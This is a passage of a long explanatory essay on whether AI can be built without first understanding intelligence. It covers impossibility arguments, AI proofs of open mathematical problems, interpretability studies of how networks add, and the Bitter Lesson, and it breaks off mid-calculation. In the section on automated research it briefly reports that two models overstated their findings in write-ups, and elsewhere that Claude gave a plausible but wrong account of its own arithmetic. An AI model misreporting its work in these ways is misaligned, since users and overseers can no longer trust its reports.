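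His readers disagree about how much he changed his mind. Some think the 2008 post mocked only the marketing of neural networks as revolutionary and new, although he also commented there that he was no fan of neural networks. One defender says he never denied that they could work, objected mainly that they would be hard to make safe, and has admitted getting the timing wrong. Another reader remembers him still leaning towards hand-written symbolic methods some time between 2014 and 2017. Someone else had heard that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 surprised him. These last two accounts are weak evidence because they rely on memory, and one is second-hand.

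His published statements are enough to judge the claim. Critics are wrong to say he claimed that neural networks would never work. But in 2008 he advised people to expect progress from understanding, and in 2023 he expected AI built without that understanding to surpass humanity, perhaps without another breakthrough. He had dropped the claim about delay but kept his warning about safety, which the success of neural networks does not refute.

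### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made a much stronger claim. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argued that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. They compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument, which in simplified form is:

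1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and such models of complex systems are impossible.
4. So AGI is impossible.

By a complex system they mean one that, among other things, takes in energy from outside, changes with its surroundings and is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a process that is not. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players is

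½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so their combined wealth should grow by 5 percent a round. But a single player who wins and loses equally often has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money after every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 percent. Someone who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90.

Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is non-ergodic too. A network's good score on past examples predicts how it will do on new ones only if both come from the same distribution, and they argue that in human life this never holds. But their example does not show that non-ergodic processes are beyond mathematics, since two lines of arithmetic were enough to work out what happens to the player. They say that real complex systems are not so simple, so the impossibility must come from something other than non-ergodicity.

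In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at the same university as Smith, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that no one knows a method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method exists. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence for the first. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Landgrebe and Smith cite that result as an example of what they mean but offer no comparable proof. They rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to which Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

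Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such good models, since human drivers are imperfect and a driverless car only has to have fewer serious accidents than they do. Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never demanded perfection, and that nobody can model even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. When Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of their main examples, has to do with cognition, they pointed out that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of it, which matters only to someone who accepts premise 1.

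Premise 1 is the weakest part of the argument. It is the strict reading again, on which a machine has to work the way people do, and Deep Blue showed how unreliable that reading is. In their 2023 book, Landgrebe and Smith praise the "tremendous successes" of translation and image recognition as narrow achievements, and neither required anyone to emulate a brain. They also say that people respond well to new situations that nobody can model mathematically. If so, coping with such situations does not require a model of them. They reply that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a model. But a trained network's model only has to be good enough for its tasks, and that doesn't require predicting what a particular brain will do.

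In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply to people who cite rising test scores. OpenAI had checked 138 problems in a popular programming test and found faults in 59.4 percent of them, and several models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test does not prove them right. They predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests held back from training, because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of this prediction, since nobody could have put the solutions into the training data.

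### A theorem about learning

These arguments all concern what builders would have to know. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) instead makes a formal argument about learning. It claims to prove that creating human-like intelligence is computationally intractable, meaning possible in principle but too slow to be practical. The paper accepts that the mind is a kind of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but claims that nobody can find it by learning from data.

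They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. The examples contain no errors or bias, and any method of machine learning is available, including those nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

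Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random choice. If there are 200 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time, and A only has to do a little better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, increases, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

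The standard is deliberately low, because if even this task is intractable, the real one, with messy data and higher standards, must be at least as hard.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. It is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast way to learn, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, by feeding it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then checking whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. According to the argument, Dr. Ingenia therefore has no fast way to learn.

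*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Their informal account is about the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already believed, but they did not show that human behaviour is one of the things fast methods can't learn.

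Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs", which leaves every step of the proof the same. The proof would then show that nobody can train a network to do what AlexNet did in 2012, and that no machine can learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and what people write mostly obeys grammar. A learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit such structure, as convolutional networks suit photographs. The distributions known to defeat learning include the output of cryptographic functions, which people designed to look random. One possible repair to the proof is that people can compute such functions by hand. Guerzhoy answers that they would need pen and paper, and that a learner who saw the written steps might find the task much easier.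 He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-like intelligence.

AlphaGo had already passed a small version of Dr. Ingenia's test, since its policy network predicted human moves far better than chance. Language models do something similar when they predict what people will write next. These successes count against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that performance could not scale up, but they can't refute the theorem behind it, which is about how difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit.

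### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This made it possible to test Deutsch's claim about creativity and Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about new material.

The best-known result is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026.

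Another concerns how many steps it takes to multiply two large square grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about n³ operations for matrices with n rows. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the true value is 9/4. The proof gives a faster method and shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

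OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a better idea of how often this works. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

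These results refute Landgrebe and Smith's prediction as they worded it, because a proof that nobody had found is a sequence absent from the training material. Mathematics has fixed rules, so it is not a complex system in their terms, and they could still argue that success there does not show that a machine could look after children in a playground. That claim would be narrower than their prediction, which covered all new material.

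The result is more mixed for Deutsch. He had said that new knowledge needs new guesses, and that training a program to meet a testable objective would never produce a mind able to make them. Yet in many of these proofs, the ideas came from a program trained this way. The matrix result is especially strong evidence of original ideas, since a model that only repeated its field's opinions would have aimed for 2. No philosopher had explained creativity in the meantime. If step 3 means that trained programs cannot have original ideas, these results refute it.

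If step 3 means that models cannot choose their own aims, these results don't test it, because people picked the 4,000 problems and typed the prompts. Altman's test requires the model to pick the problem and explain why, and quantum gravity remains unsolved. Mathematics also has a fixed standard for whether an answer is right, which Deutsch thinks science lacks.

### Research with no proof to check

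Results are much weaker where answers cannot be checked as easily. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

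In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human researchers then judged the two results and rejected both.

Deutsch would expect this. He describes discovery as guessing followed by criticism, and the overstated write-ups suggest that the models were poor critics of their own work. But Karpathy's account of verifiability explains the results about as well. A new training method can be scored, but each attempt takes an expensive experiment, whereas a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, so a model can practise on far more proofs. If Karpathy is right, the gap should narrow as experiments get cheaper and developers find better ways to judge research, whereas Deutsch would expect it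 to last until someone explains creativity.

One study used only two models and the other only two questions, so the evidence can't separate these explanations. Deutsch's claim has not been refuted for research of this kind, just as Dreyfus's claim about translation had not been refuted in 1970. The machines have failed so far, but nobody has shown that they failed for lack of a theory.

### Consciousness

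People make the same argument about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. They say that nobody can build a machine that has experiences because nobody knows how brains produce them.

It is easy to confuse intelligence with consciousness. Afflictor's *No Brain On Earth Is Yet Close To Knowing What Brains Do* introduces Deutsch's *Aeon* essay as an explanation of why engineers cannot create "truly conscious machines", but the opening it quotes is about the brain's ability to understand things such as why there are infinitely many primes. A machine might have that ability without being conscious, or be conscious without having it.

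In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith write that to explain consciousness we would have to understand every cell, and every part of a cell, that contributes to it. Even if an explanation requires this, building something conscious may not. Evolution produced conscious animals without anyone understanding consciousness, so understanding is not necessary for consciousness to arise.

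That refutes the most general version, but not the version about machines. Refuting the second would require showing that a particular machine is conscious, and no agreed test exists. We judge that other people are conscious because they resemble us and tell us about their experiences. A language model resembles us much less, and because it learned from human writing, it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

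So the claim has not been shown to be right or wrong, and it may stay that way for a long time, because a good test would probably require the missing theory. The lack of a theory is also a problem for the people who make the argument, because if nobody knows what makes a brain conscious, builders who can't know how to make a conscious machine still can't be sure that they haven't made one by accident.

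## Networks that learned to add, and how their method was found

Anyone can check whether a machine adds correctly, whereas there is no agreed test for consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky used addition in his 2007 parable *Artificial Addition*, a year before he argued more broadly that AI needed a theory of intelligence. People have since carried out one of the schemes he mocked in the parable, and researchers have partly worked out how the resulting machines add.

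### The parable

The people in the parable can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators look up answers in a table that experts typed in by hand. The table stops at a hundred, so entering "two hundred plus two hundred" gives an error message. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

People propose different ways to build a machine that can do arithmetic. Some want it to learn about numbers by observing apples, as children do, or by reading the Web. Others suggest evolution, a brain scan or a much bigger computer. One person wants to train neural networks that would "do arithmetic without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do arithmetic".

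Yudkowsky thought they were all avoiding the real job of finding out what arithmetic is. He concluded that it is dangerous to believe statements you could not work out for yourself. The calculators are like tape recorders, because they play back sums that people put in and cannot produce new ones. He also concluded that it is dangerous to work around a gap in your knowledge instead of filling it. He wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," and compared working around the gap to shooting blindfolded at a distant target.

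A reader commented that a blind shot is more likely to hit than no shot. Training a network also differs from shooting blind, because gradient descent corrects the aim after every shot. Another commenter compared AGI to William Tell's target, where a near miss could do great harm. That is a claim about safety, and it would hold even if blind shots often hit.

### Memorising, then generalising

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes got every training example right early on but did badly on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

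Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2, and on a 113-hour clock 100 + 20 is 7.

The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and used the rest as a test. The network soon got all the training sums right, but did poorly on the test. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. A table of memorised answers could not have done this, so the network had acquired a method that nobody had programmed.

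### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which lands on 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of the tip of the clock hand. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

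cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 270 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 150 degrees they are −0.87 and 0.5. So the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, the neighbours would score more than 0.998, so the right answer would score barely above them. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five dials that turn at different speeds. The table shows how a second dial, turning 150 degrees for each hour, would help on the 12-hour clock.

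| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the 30-degree dial | Score on the 150-degree dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one dial the winning margin is 0.13, and with two it is 1.

The researchers first noticed repeating patterns in the weights, then altered the network to check that it relied on them. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies in their account, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent instead. They also replaced 433 of the 512 nodes in one layer with formulas from their account, and the accuracy did not change.

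Once Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for, they could follow the dials through training. The dials began to form after about 1,400 passes and were largely in place by 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. The training procedure also shrank all the weights a little at each step, which gradually removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only after that. The sudden improvement therefore came from a slow change that the test scores had not shown. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

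The researchers wrote that the work took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though the network was tiny and did only one task. They also already knew trigonometry, which helped. The people in the parable could have trained the same network, because they could supply correct answers by instinct, but they would have found its method much harder to recognise.

### A rival method

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They called the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

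The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies towards 7. Any two numbers that add up to 2 on this clock have their halfway point on the line through 1 and 7, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on.

This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because the point halfway between them is always the centre. The sums 10 + 4 and 8 + 2 have different answers, 2 and 10, but the same halfway point. The networks compensated by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When the researchers cut one network down to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

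Small changes to a network's design could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel. The task, the training examples and the final score were not enough to tell which method a network used.

Researchers took longer to explain why training produces these dials. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that several dial speeds compete within each node. The random starting weights give one speed an advantage, and it grows exponentially faster than the rest until it dominates. This explanation came four years after the first report of grokking. It applies to two-layer networks, and the theory mostly uses a simpler type of node than the main experiments.

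### How language models add

Language models learn to add while learning to predict text, much of it from the Web, so they combine two of the schemes in the parable.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three mid-sized models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 percent.

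Inside these models, the numbers lie roughly along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Distance along the spring corresponds to a number's size, while position around the coil repeats at regular intervals. The helix coils in four ways at once, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The coil that repeats every 10 represents the last digit. Each increase of 1 is a 36-degree turn, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, or a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

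To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum and replaced its internal values for one of the numbers with values calculated from the helix for a different number. They then measured how far this pushed the model towards the new answer. At best, the helix values had about 86 percent of the effect of inserting the model's own values for the new number. Values from a polynomial curve, which does not repeat, had only 37 percent of that effect.

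They could also say roughly where in GPT-J the addition happens. Layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They suspected that the model combines the two numbers using the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate the exact step.

Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other determined that the last digit was 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

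The last-digit path also helped the model with unexpected tasks, such as predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the path does what they think, although their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

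### The model's account of its own method

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, but the tracing showed the same two paths as before.

Claude gave a clear, plausible explanation of how it did arithmetic, but the explanation was wrong. Anthropic suggested that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. Michael Polanyi's cyclists, by contrast, know that they can't say how they balance.

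The general problem, described in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), is that a model explains its answer in a separate computation after giving it, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve this, so researchers have to look inside the model. Even an accurate self-description may not come from self-examination. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to.

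### Findings from 2026

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Although the model represents the months in a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving round that circle. It uses the same 28 nodes for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

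They tested this by copying internal values from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model gave the sum they expected, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never gave a month. The experiment also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. When it gave the wrong answer to a question like "twenty months after October", it had often added correctly to get 30 and then failed to convert 30 into a month.

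*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explained another kind of mistake, which the model Qwen3-4B makes when adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate what to carry before it has written the digits further right. Suppose the next column adds up to 19 and the one after that to 9. The amount to carry is 1.9 + 0.09 = 1.99, which should be rounded down to 1. If the model's estimate is slightly too high, it carries 2 and writes a digit that is one too large. Wen and colleagues used this explanation to detect and correct many of the model's errors.

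Repeating patterns alone are weak evidence that a network does arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's pattern for 10 was stronger, but a simple classifier could not use its values to identify a number's last digit better than chance. The same test worked well on the transformer. The case for the Clock and the helix therefore depends mainly on the experiments that changed the networks.

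Some trained networks also resemble the parable's calculators. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from its internal values, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. The model had not learned a rule for adding numbers beyond its training range. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied also had a fixed limit, since it could not take in a number above 112.

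### How the morals held up

The warning about working around a gap was wrong as a forecast. People trained networks to add without knowing what method the networks would use, and the networks correctly answered sums that were not in their training data. These people knew what arithmetic was, unlike the people in the parable, but training the small networks required only correct answers, which the people in the parable could also have supplied.

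The enthusiast in *Artificial Addition* was also wrong to say that the creators would never understand how their programs did arithmetic. Researchers found out a good deal, though only after the machines worked and with a lot of effort. Addition was also a favourable case because they knew exactly what a correct method had to compute, which they would not know for a skill like recognising a face or writing a good joke.

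The lesson about believing statements you could not work out for yourself still holds. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, for example, repeats what people have written about addition instead of describing what the model did. A user who believed it would have learned a correct way to add but would be wrong about how Claude did it.

Yudkowsky was also right that working around a gap in our knowledge does not supply the missing knowledge. GPT-J came out in 2021, and four years later Kantamneni and Tegmark still could not find the step in which it combines two numbers.

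## What the builders did understand, and what other technologies show

The people who trained GPT-J knew how to train a network with six billion weights, but not how it would add numbers. Builders can use ordinary calculus to work out exactly how a small change to any weight will affect the loss. They know much less about why adjusting the weights to reduce the loss leads a huge network to good answers. In December 2017, researchers argued in public about whether this partial understanding was good enough.

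### The alchemy quarrel

Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but they hardly understood.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Most builders used it because it made training faster. Its inventors thought it worked by stopping the values that reach each layer from shifting as earlier layers change. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise that made those values shift a great deal, and the networks still trained about as well. Builders had therefore used batch normalisation successfully for three years with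 an explanation that was probably wrong.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the speech in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, and wrote that engineering artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He argued that theorists like simple problems and won't take on a complex one until it has practical importance.

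LeCun also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge. They had turned to methods they could analyse, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a street light. If he was right, insisting on understanding delayed the machines that eventually worked. But the networks of that period also lacked data and fast computers, and LeCun had conceded in 2008 that hand-designed features did better with few training examples.

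Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts had picked up by training many networks. Rahimi and LeCun therefore both accepted that people could build these systems without a theory. Rahimi had also made a safety claim in the speech when he said he did not want health care and public debate to depend on alchemy.

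### Steam engines and aeroplanes

The history of the steam engine mostly supports LeCun. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

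Newcomen and Watt did understand some of how their engines worked. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and a spray of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the outside air pushed the piston down. Scientists had studied air pressure and vacuums in the previous century, although it is unclear how much of this work Newcomen knew. Watt had no theory of heat engines, but he measured how much steam a model engine used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after each spray. He therefore moved the condensing to a separate vessel that stayed cold.

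The theory later told engineers how far they could go. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that the share of heat an engine can turn into work is at most

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 16 percent. Steam at 500°C raises it to 60 percent. Someone who knows the formula knows that better valves will never get the cooler engine past 16 percent.

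Orville and Wilbur Wright had a formula for lift but no explanation of it:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

The Wright brothers calculated lift with a formula in which k is a constant for air and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. The usual value of k, 0.005, dated from the eighteenth century and was too high. The brothers arrived at about 0.0033, which by itself reduces the expected lift by a third. To measure C, they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and tested about 200 small model wings. Their 1902 glider flew much as they had calculated, and they added an engine in 1903. Between 1902 and 1918, physicists developed the theory that explains a wing's lift.

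The aeroplane came before a full theory of lift, but the Wrights had measured lift carefully. They also treated lift, thrust and control as separate problems, which means they had worked out what flying consists of. Marr wanted builders of vision systems to have that kind of understanding.

In LeCun's other examples, whether the technology came before the theory depends on which theory one picks. Radio came before information theory, as he wrote, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, decades before anyone sent a message with them. Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

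### Techniques that work and then stop improving

The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the knowledge that supports a technique its epistemic base. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he argues that this base can be very narrow. In the extreme case, people know only that the technique works. They usually found it by luck or long trial and error. They have trouble improving it because they can't tell which changes are worth trying, and if it fails somewhere new, they don't know why.

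The French confectioner Nicolas Appert published his method of canning food in 1810, half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes spoil food. Canners boiled food for hours to be safe, but some cans still went bad. In the 1890s, researchers at MIT measured how long heat takes to reach the middle of a can and kill the bacteria there, so canners could base cooking times on those measurements.

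Arctic seal hunting is a much older case. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes it in *Richard Sutton*, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Finding a seal, killing it and preparing the meat safely takes too many steps for anyone to reason out alone. People copied their elders and made small changes, and the method improved over generations. This refutes the claim that people must understand a complicated technique before they can develop it, but the process was extremely slow.

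Neural networks kept improving after 2012, although Mokyr's account might have suggested that they would soon stall. One reason is that experiments on them are so easy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight at every step of training and repeat the experiment. A canner, by contrast, had to wait weeks or months to find out whether a batch had spoiled. The builders' epistemic base also grew, but they learned mostly about training and very little about how people see or speak.

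### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for leaving out knowledge of the capacity comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, wrote that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods had been general ones that could make use of more computing power. He described a recurring pattern:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program.
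2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts much more computation into search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, computing gets so much cheaper that a method able to use the extra power overtakes the others.

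Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Speech, Go and vision fit his argument well, since Jelinek's counting, AlphaGo Zero's self-play and AlexNet's filters all beat methods that contained more human knowledge. Chess is less clear, because people wrote Deep Blue's scoring formula. Sutton also chose tasks on which learning had won, whereas depth cameras, for example, still rely on geometry that people worked out.

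The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People no longer wrote rules for recognising objects, but they designed the networks, labelled millions of pictures and worked out how to train on them. Vision transformers weakened his main example, convolution, by doing well without it a year later. But Brooks was right that training still takes a lot of human skill, most of which is understanding of the method.

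*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) raises the different objection that language models depend on text people wrote. A Go program can generate as many training games as it needs, but people have to write the books a language model learns from. Adding text written by a model does not remove this dependence, because that model also learned from people. Developers also choose training text by checking which selections raise scores on particular tests, which the essay compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

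This is a good reason not to credit computation alone, but it doesn't support premise 2, because a model can learn from the products of a skill that nobody understands. The people who wrote the text were using language, and hardly any of them were explaining how they did it.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton now shares part of this objection. He told Patel in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

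Sutton's reason is that a language model learns what a person would say, and in ordinary conversation it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. A program with a goal can try something and find out whether it worked. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it on experience, as they had already done with mathematics problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice people always got locked into it.

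In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask objects that throwing away what people and evolution have already learned would require an enormous amount of computation. Sutton doesn't object to prior knowledge as such. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company they founded, he suggests that future robots could copy what earlier robots had learned, though the first robot would still have to learn it.

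At MIT in May 2026, Sutton described his alternative, OaK, a design in which a program keeps setting itself new problems and learning from them. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he had no large-scale example, mainly because networks that learn continually still tend to forget what they learned or lose the ability to learn. His forecast is untested. If it comes true, it will count against language models but won't support the understanding-first argument, because Sutton wants people to build even less knowledge into programs.

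### Predicting how good a network will be

Builders have learned to predict some results of training before they pay for it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's prediction error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

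L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these terms shrink.

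The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, N^a is about 4,870 and D^b is about 2,520, so

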